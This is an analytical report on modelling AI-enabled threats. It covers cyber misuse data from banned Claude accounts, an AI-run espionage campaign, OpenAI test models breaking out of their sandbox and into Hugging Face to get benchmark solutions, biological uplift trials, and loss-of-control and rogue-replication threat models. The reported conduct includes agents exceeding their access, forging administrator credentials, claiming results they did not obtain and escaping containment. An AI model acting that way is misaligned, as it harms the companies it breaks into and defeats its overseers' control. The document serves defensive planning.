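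The exercise for our firm takes about 90 minutes, and only the facilitator has the scenario. Every ten minutes the facilitator adds one fact, and the players have to make a decision before they hear the next. The scenario begins at nine on a Friday evening, when a customer rings to complain that the order page is slow. The players must decide whether to disconnect the portal and who may authorise it. On Monday in the scenario, a message arrives threatening to publish customer records. The players then have to decide who calls the customers, and what list to use if the customer list is on a locked server.

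The players have to be able to win, so when they do something sensible, the facilitator can switch to a version of the scenario in which the attack fails. Otherwise the attack succeeds whatever they do, which is the same fault as in the original form. RAND's return to the present makes a good last half hour, with players discussing which single purchase or phone number would have changed the ending if it had been in place last month.

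### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Exercises show what could happen, but finding out what attackers actually do with AI requires records of misuse. The companies that run the models hold most of these records. DeepMind's list of misuse attempts was an early example of such a record.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives more detail. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done with Claude and matched the actions to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

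| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, nearly always malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Gaining privileges and causing the final damage | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 6.5% |

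Most attackers used AI to prepare, and only 54 accounts used it to move around a network. That figure doesn't show how many attackers got that far, because the others may have moved between machines without AI, used a different model or never broken into anything. We guessed in our sheet that staff time after the break-in limits the ransomware group. The table is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

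Use of Claude inside networks was growing, though. Between the first and second halves of the year, searches for accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves.

#### A score that adds

Anthropic also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The usual formulas for expected harm multiply their factors instead, because an attack that lacks one of them does no harm.

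Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and a risk score of zero can hide some that do. They describe an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The user has no bad intent, so multiplication would give a risk of zero. It would also give zero for someone who deliberately builds working malware but has no known victim yet.

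The invented figures below rate each part from 0 to 1 and convert the results to a scale of 100. They use a plain average, which is simpler than Anthropic's score.

| Case | Attacker | Model's help | Impact | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exploit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| Malware with no victim yet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Middling in every respect | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 22 | 60 |

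Multiplying would lead the company to ignore two cases it should look at. Adding keeps them in view but makes three very different cases look alike. Guru and colleagues accept this and say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A planner therefore can't treat an ARiES score as a probability, or assume that a score of 60 means twice the danger of a 30.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. A change in which accounts left enough detail to study could also have raised the share.

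Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation with scores (0.27), accounting for only about 7% of their variation. It also made no difference whether people used the chat window, the API or Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts had misused.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. I would not rely much on this result, because it comes partly from the scoring itself, which gives lateral movement one of its highest risk weights. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. The technique weights should be checked too.

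The data also come from one provider, which banned the accounts, selected those it had enough detail on and designed the score. The data exclude attackers who avoided detection and anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own machines, as our ransomware group probably does.

In response, Anthropic updated its automated filters to look for the techniques associated with high scores, and began developing signals for attacks in which an AI carries out many steps by itself. Its most capable models now block prohibited requests, such as ransomware development or mass data theft, as they come in. For work that both attackers and defenders do, a verification programme lets vetted defenders continue. Anthropic also began talks with MITRE about how ATT&CK could describe AI agents.

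### Why one ordinary-looking campaign scored 100

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and used it to survey targets, exploit weaknesses, move through networks and take data out. The AI decided much of what to do next itself. In its original report, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed results it hadn't obtained.

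The GTG-1002 campaign got the maximum risk score of 100, although the number of techniques it used was not unusual. It used 30 across 13 tactics, much like dozens of the medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the AI linked the techniques into one operation.

A list of phases describes the steps of an attack but leaves out what happens between them. Suppose an attack has five steps, and after each one a person spends three hours reading the results and deciding what to do next. That takes 15 hours per attack, so someone who works 45 hours a week can run three attacks a week. If an AI makes those decisions and the person spends only an hour approving each attack, the same person can run 45. The list of phases could stay exactly the same even though the number of attacks rose fifteenfold.

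SaferAI's simulated experts never found the number of attempts per attacker to be the largest source of added risk. GTG-1002 is only one case, but it makes me suspect they set that number too low.

Linking steps also makes each failed attempt matter less. If each way of completing a step works 10% of the time, a tired human might give up after two, but an AI that tries 20 would succeed at least once 88% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). They rarely are, since a well-run network tends to resist many of them for the same reason, and every failure gives somebody another chance to notice. Still, an analyst who records a 10% success rate ought to say whether that is per try or per attack.

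### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Press reports blamed a "rogue" AI agent for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before the company knew whose agent it was.

The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines. It then gained wider control of that machine, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets, and was still checking whether it had touched customer data.

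Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their usual refusals reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages and used the flaw to work their way to a machine that did have access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

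"Rogue" is only partly right, because nobody at OpenAI told the models to target Hugging Face, but they were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them. OpenAI also had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud. In a separate run, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

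| Phase | What happened | Fit with the four-phase template |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | Models could find and use unknown flaws in real systems | Good |
| Access and weaponisation | The models were already running inside OpenAI, with refusals reduced for the test | Partial: the form lists "internal deployment" but assumes that an attacker wants access |
| Initial breach | The models broke out of OpenAI's test environment, then into Hugging Face | Poor: the form has one blank, and here two companies suffered a breach |
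| Escalation cascade | Stolen credentials opened further servers until Hugging Face contained the intrusion | Partial: the attack spread, but never became unstoppable |

The replacement questions proposed earlier aren't much better. If asked "Who attacks, what do they want, and why would they choose this target?", most analysts would have written down a criminal gang or a spy agency, and few would have thought of a model trying to cheat on a test.

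GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that broke into a real company in this incident. The stronger prototype may have done the hard parts, but even so, a model's failure on the hardest range is poor evidence that real networks are safe from it.

#### Noise, weekends and refusals

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face and that most of them failed. It also showed some caution, running every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected the signals and exposed the intrusion, but only after the agent had spread over a weekend, even though thousands of failures should have made it easy to detect. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. Our firm was considering the same measure for its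 contractor's days off, and Hugging Face concluded that it needed it despite being far better equipped.

Hugging Face also had a problem that few written chains would include. Commercial AI models refused to help it analyse the attack, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. It ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. A small firm could simply ask its contractor now who would read the logs after an attack and with what tools. It should also keep a copy of the logs where someone with a stolen administrator account can't delete them.

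Like OpenAI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of a test. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people, and resumed most testing once it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. Organisations that run such tests should write a scenario in which the test is the source of the attack.

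### Changing the written scenario

A finding should change only the lines it is relevant to. The Hugging Face intrusion adds a possible attacker and a route between two companies, but one incident is almost no evidence of how many to expect each year. A range result belongs under capability, along with its cost and whether anybody was defending, and shouldn't change the firm's estimate for its own backups. Anthropic's study is evidence of which steps attackers were using AI for, at least among those using Claude.

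The firm can use results from its own drills to update its probabilities, though a few drills shouldn't move them to 0% or 100%. A simple rule is to divide the number of successes plus one by the number of drills plus two. Before any drills, this gives a 1/2 chance that someone answers a weekend alarm within an hour. The chance rises to 2/3 after one success in one drill, and to 4/5 after three in three. The rule assumes that people respond to drills as they would to real alarms, so the person on call mustn't know when a drill is coming.

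Suppose the contractor runs both of the small tests. The portal's account opens the office network, as the sheet assumed, and nobody answers the Friday alarm until Monday. The revised entries might read:

> The *attacker* is the ransomware group, or possibly an AI agent that nobody aimed at the firm. The *link between steps* is an AI that picks the next move, so a failed attempt sets the attacker back by minutes. For *escalation*, a test in December confirmed that the portal's account works on the office network. For *detection*, a test alarm on a Friday evening went unanswered for 60 hours. The *next test* is to repeat both once the accounts are separate and the alarm rings a phone.

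If the test had shown that the portal's account opened nothing, better backups would have replaced separate accounts at the top of the list. A test is probably not worth paying for if its result couldn't change the order of spending.

The sheet is due for review in March 2027, but the firm should review it sooner if a model beats active defenders on a realistic range, an open-weight model solves Zero Energy, an attack on a similar firm becomes public, or an alarm at the firm turns out to be real. Routine changes, such as a new contractor or a new version of the portal, should also prompt an early review, because either can make many of the entries wrong at once.

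Headlines alone shouldn't prompt the firm to rewrite its attack-chain sheet. After the Zero Energy result, for example, the firm needed to rewrite only the lines that relied on a well-configured network. If it had no such lines, it could note the date and leave the sheet unchanged.

It should also keep the old versions. Comparing them after a year or two will show which estimates needed revising and in which direction, and a planner who has made the same kind of error three times can start correcting for it.

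## Biological misuse, loss of control and gradual harm

The four-phase template suits ransomware fairly well because a criminal has to get into a network from outside. Biological misuse differs because much of the work happens in a laboratory. When developers lose control of an AI system, the attacker is the system itself. Gradual harms, such as a slow loss of human influence, may occur without an attacker, a breach or the failure of any single safeguard.

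### Biological misuse

BlueDot uses bioterrorism to show how to break a scenario into steps. In its example, an attacker gets access to a capable AI system, receives guidance from it, obtains materials, produces a pathogen and releases it, and the pathogen spreads. Merging the first two steps and adding the attacker's intent gives six broad stages.

| Stage | Place in the four-phase template | Examples of defences |
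|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | Ways for people to report concerns |
| Knowledge | Capability emergence; access | Refusals, monitoring of what models are asked |
| Materials | "Preparation steps" | Screening of DNA orders, flagging of suspicious purchases |
| Production | "Preparation steps" | Licensing of equipment, oversight of laboratories |
| Release | Initial breach | Police and intelligence work |
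| Spread | Escalation cascade | Early detection, vaccines, public health measures |

The template's last phase fits biological misuse better than ransomware, because infections compound. The middle fits poorly, because materials and production have to share one blank, which BlueDot Impact designed for tasks such as fine-tuning a model. The "first domino" has to be the release, by which time the weapon already exists. An analyst who follows the template will probably write a lot about AI models and epidemics but little about laboratories.

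### What the uplift trials measured

Nobody can ethically test the whole chain, so researchers test parts of it. They usually compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet.

The clearest gains are at the knowledge stage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

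The production stage looks different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI with its safety filters off, and the rest could use only the internet.

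| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Finished the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Passed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

With only nine finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks, and their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

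The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, so the gap between their results is informative. Hong's participants had to work out what to do as well as do it. If the fourfold gain in accuracy had carried over to the laboratory, about 20 of the 77 participants with AI would have finished, but only 4 did.

The trial also gave all participants a fully equipped laboratory, so its 5.2% figure is a conditional probability for someone who already has a place to work and the materials. An analyst who used that figure for the whole chain would leave out the stage of acquiring a laboratory and materials, where many of the physical defences are.

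#### Hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks and found that one cause of the result was participants' use of the wrong materials. They looked at one task in which participants first chose materials and a method on a computer, then did the laboratory work. The original analysis counted people as correct if the right materials were among those they requested, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Many readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people get from practice and find hard to write down.

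| AI group, one task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded with their choices | 56 (93%) | 29 (48%) |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 (21% of 56) | 12 (41% of 29) |

Both versions multiply out to the same 20%, but the bottleneck differs. In the first count, nearly everybody chose well and then failed at the bench. In the second, people failed on screen about as often as at the bench, often after the AI had given them wrong advice.

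This matters for forecasts because better models can correct bad advice far more easily than they can correct poor laboratory technique. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had still succeeded in the laboratory, there would have been 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the SecureBio and RAND researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so planners should note the date of the 5.2% figure as carefully as they would for a cyber benchmark.

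Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard. They separate routine skills, which people learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years. The distinction is useful, though about 19 in 20 of Hong's novices had not finished after eight weeks. But those novices had no teacher, and an attacker might have more time.

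#### Which baseline, and which attacker

Reflection, an AI developer, used a different comparison for its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan better than Kimi K3 did. The trial covered planning but not laboratory work, and it was too small for statistical significance.

Comparing a new model with one that is already available makes sense for a release decision, because an attacker who can't use Beam can use Kimi. But using this baseline repeatedly could hide a trend. If five releases in a row each helped attackers 20% more than the last, each might look acceptable, but together they would multiply the level of help by about 2.5.

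Most of the laboratory evidence also concerns beginners. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in AI's favour but had too few participants to confirm it. Yet people with some university training may gain more than beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

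Anthropic saw signs of this when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others kept them in their later work. The biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

Real cases support this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) concerns trained users, not amateurs. Ze Shen Chin notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people, had both the expertise and a sophisticated laboratory. Such an attacker has already mostly completed the knowledge and production stages. An analyst who writes the chain around a novice would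 direct money to model safeguards, while one who writes it around an insider would direct more of it to oversight of laboratories and staff. The four-phase template has no place to specify the attacker, so the analyst may make this choice without noticing.

### Why defences gather at the physical stages

An attacker still needs materials, whichever model gives the advice. Orders leave records, and a supplier can stop a shipment, whereas nobody can recall a published model. In DNA synthesis screening, for example, companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and can refuse to fill it.

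The best recent evidence comes from *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), which tested four screening programs on dangerous sequences that AI had rewritten to look different. Two of them reliably caught even shorter pieces than the US screening framework requires, and the other two improved after an upgrade. This is encouraging, but the developers had recently patched all four to cope with AI. The test also covers only the software, so it doesn't show how many companies screen their orders, how they respond to alarms, or how many attackers would find another supplier. Horvitz calls for new approaches because AI keeps changing what the software has to catch.

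Anthropic has tested the same stage from the attacker's side and found that its models could get past some screening criteria but could not reliably complete the whole task. The company plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory. So there is decent evidence that screening software can recognise disguised orders, but very little evidence about how much screening lowers the chance of an attack.

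Defences at the knowledge stage are easier to measure, partly because their side effects show up quickly. When Claude Fable 5 detected a risky biology question, it switched to a weaker model, and it often did this for harmless questions about health or schoolwork. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If Anthropic is right that the remaining protection is adequate, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary.

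Some developers protect specialised biological AI tools by withholding their code and data, but this protection may not last. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private mainly delays access to its capabilities.

Automation could also move the physical bottleneck. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain requests into experiments on DNA. People still built and supplied the laboratory and dealt with some breakdowns, and it has not shown that novices could do dangerous work. But if many such laboratories take outside requests, preventing misuse will depend less on users' lack of skill and more on operators' checks. Operators could screen experiments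 much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders.

Defences at the physical stages are probably the right place for a government to spend first, since they work against attackers who use any AI model or none. This judgement rests on how hard those stages are for an attacker to avoid. The effect of screening on real attacks is unknown.

### When the system is the attacker

In the ransomware sheet, "access" means a criminal obtaining a model. That definition doesn't fit a scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, because no one has to obtain the model, so the four phases change meaning.

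| Phase | Ransomware | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI can help a criminal | AI can pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing |
| Access and weaponisation | The criminal obtains a model | People give the system access to data, money or other systems |
| Initial breach | The criminal enters the network | The system misuses its access, perhaps while doing an ordinary task |
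| Escalation cascade | The attack spreads | The system gains resources or makes itself harder to stop |

The second row changes the most. A company tries to keep burglars out, but it deliberately gives an AI agent passwords because the agent can't do its job without them, so nothing at that stage has to look suspicious.

Anthropic describes the danger as a set of three conditions rather than a chain: people rely heavily on the system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to act on its own and hide its actions. A system that meets all three could plausibly take actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The company thinks this threat model applies to Claude Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models. It found Mythos 5.1 somewhat better at covert action than its predecessors, but judged that this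 did not raise the risk above the level it assessed in August.

These conditions have no order, so there is no first event that sets off the rest. They also don't end in a visible disaster. The point of no return could come years before anybody is hurt, so asking whether anyone would notice is more useful here than asking how the problem spreads.

All three conditions must hold, so removing any one would take a system outside this threat model. However, customers pay for reliance and access, so a developer will find those two hard to give up. The remaining defences are to limit each agent's permissions, monitor its work and make sure people could continue without it.

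METR's threat model for a more extreme case, which it calls rogue replication, describes copies of a model that end up outside anyone's control, acquire money and pay for computing power to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this reaching a large scale, and expected authorities to have trouble shutting down a population that had already spread. This version does form a chain, and defenders can target the attacker's need for resources. Developers can secure their models before the first step. After that, much depends on banks and computing companies, which would hardly appear in a threat model about one AI agent inside one firm.

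Chin covers sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people. The usual argument is that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that nearly any goal would give it a reason to seek power. If both claims are right, catastrophe is the default. Writers seldom describe how it would happen, so Chin had to borrow a pathway from a work of fiction. Almost all the safeguards are at the start of that pathway, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

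Those three descriptions all concern loss of control, but they suggest quite different budgets. Some of the difference reflects a real disagreement about whether late defences would work. A system far cleverer than its overseers might get round all of them, in which case only the early ones count. But Chin's pathway would have few late defences even if they worked, because few people have written down what would happen in the late stages.

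Late defences can matter for systems like today's, as monitoring did at Hugging Face. A planner should therefore write down how capable the imagined system is before deciding which stages to spend money on, because "an AI escapes" is as vague a description as "the attackers use AI".

### Harm without an intruder

Gradual harm fits the template worst. Suppose companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, officials accept AI advice because it is usually good, and voters lose influence because governments depend less on their work and taxes. Each decision may be lawful and sensible. An analyst who has to name an initial breach could pick the first mass redundancy or the first automated ministry, or could find no breach at all.

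In a concentration-of-power scenario, the closest equivalent to an intruder may already hold office. A president or chief executive can replace sceptical staff with obedient AI systems without breaking into anything. The early steps can all be within their authority, and the template's "access" blank would contain only an ordinary purchase.

BlueDot's staff member met this problem when listing risks. Even the best lists neglected cases in which developers align AI successfully and no user is directly malicious. For bioterrorism, the staff member could mostly consider one scenario at a time. Gradual loss of control involved interacting failures almost everywhere, including in the systems meant to keep things on track. Any one failure would usually be fine by itself, which made the causal chain "a lot less clear on how to intervene".

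Part of the difficulty is that institutions can fail in many combinations, and an attack chain follows only one route through them. With ten institutions, there are ten possible single failures, 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three.

#### Drawing the pathway anyway

Chin's pathway models go from a hazard to an event to a consequence. Comparing four of them shows where that structure begins to fit poorly.

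| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | A model with the relevant capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and deaths |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Energy-hungry data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
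| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable world | "Could be triggered by any event" | War |

Only the first has an event in the ordinary sense of something that happens on a particular day. The second and third are trends. In the fourth, the line for the event is nearly empty, which is accurate but gives a defender nothing to prevent.

For gradual loss of control, Chin imagines AI displacing people from paid work until they can't afford basic needs. The hazard is capable AI, which most people want, so little can be done at the start of the chain. The measures therefore come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still live decently.

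The line doesn't show that those later measures can depend on what came before. Governments provide income support partly because citizens can vote, strike and withhold taxes. If people lose that influence along with their jobs, the harm weakens the defence against it. Showing this would require an arrow from the consequence back to the safeguard. Someone who saw only the forward arrows might advise waiting to see whether unemployment rises, but by then the people who need help could have less power to demand it.

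Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear and involving many agents, so the straight pathway simplifies a risk that the paper treats as more complicated. The paper compares this risk to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets lost nearly $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour, though much of the loss was brief. A large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years handing markets over to algorithms. A chain that started with the sell order would lead to rules about large orders, while one that started with automation would lead to rules about how much trading to automate and how the programs should interact.

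### Looking for unsafe interactions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a different approach, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), because accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. The analyst looks for ways the parts fail to keep one another within safe limits. Chin lists STPA among the suitable methods for non-linear risks.

The analysis has four steps:

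1. Name the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, including the feedback each controller receives.
3. For every control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it in the wrong circumstances, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Look for reasons why each of those might happen.

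In one hypothetical scenario, a city council uses AI to draft decisions about housing support. Officials approve the drafts, a panel hears appeals, and councillors can suspend the AI. The loss is that people become homeless because of wrong decisions that nobody can correct.

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves a draft | The draft is wrong | The official now has 210 cases a day instead of 21 |
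| The panel overturns a decision | It fails to do so | It reads a summary by the same AI |
| Managers reduce the caseload | They act too late | Fast approvals look like evidence of good drafts |
| Councillors suspend the AI | They never do it | The staff who could take over have left |

In a seven-hour day, an official can spend 20 minutes on each of 21 cases, but only two minutes on each of 210. The official still approves every decision, so the safeguard is formally in place. Nobody attacked the council and no program malfunctioned. Even the bad approvals might do only limited harm if the panel read the original files or the council still had people who could do the work.

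The table suggests defences that an analyst using a chain might have missed: a limit on cases per official, appeals that don't rely on the same AI, and a few days each year when staff work without it. These defences protect relationships between people, so they are hard to describe as blocking a step. With a chain, the analyst would have had to choose one row as the first step, and the council might have fixed only that one.

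STPA has drawbacks too. This small example has four control actions, so step 3 produces 16 questions. A ministry with 200 control actions would have to answer 800 before looking for causes. The method gives no probabilities, so the council couldn't use it to rank the findings by expected harm, and would still have to decide whether to pay for caseworkers or for a better appeals panel.

It also depends on being able to draw the diagram. People can draw a council's lines of authority after a few interviews, but for a national economy they would disagree about who controls what. Where the risk is concentration of power, the person at the top of the diagram may want the outcome that the analyst calls a loss. Recommending better controls to that person won't help much, so the analysis would have to start from a body that can restrain them, such as a court or legislature.

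### The case for a forced chain

Defenders of chain models can accept most of this and still write the chain. Chin began by complaining that discussions of catastrophic AI risk are often vague about how today's systems would lead to disaster. The claim that "people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford basic needs" is much easier to dispute than "humanity gradually loses influence", because it depends on displaced workers finding no other work and governments not replacing their income. A sceptic can say that a tax on AI companies would pay for the support, and whoever wrote the chain then has to explain why the tax wouldn't pass or wouldn't last.

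That explanation may be the most valuable part of the exercise. In this example, it leads those arguing over the straight chain to notice a missing backward arrow, from people's loss of economic power to their ability to obtain support.

The reply works only if somebody does argue. A chain can help readers spot a doubtful assumption between two of its steps, but it doesn't help them much to find a connection nobody has thought of, and they may stop looking for one once every box is filled.

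Analysts can reduce that danger by leaving a blank unfilled and writing the reason beside it. A note such as "No breach, because every step is lawful" is more informative to a colleague than an invented intruder. The council could begin with a chain, which might take an afternoon, and move on to STPA if two or more phases were still empty or if a safeguard depended on the people or institutions that the harm was weakening.
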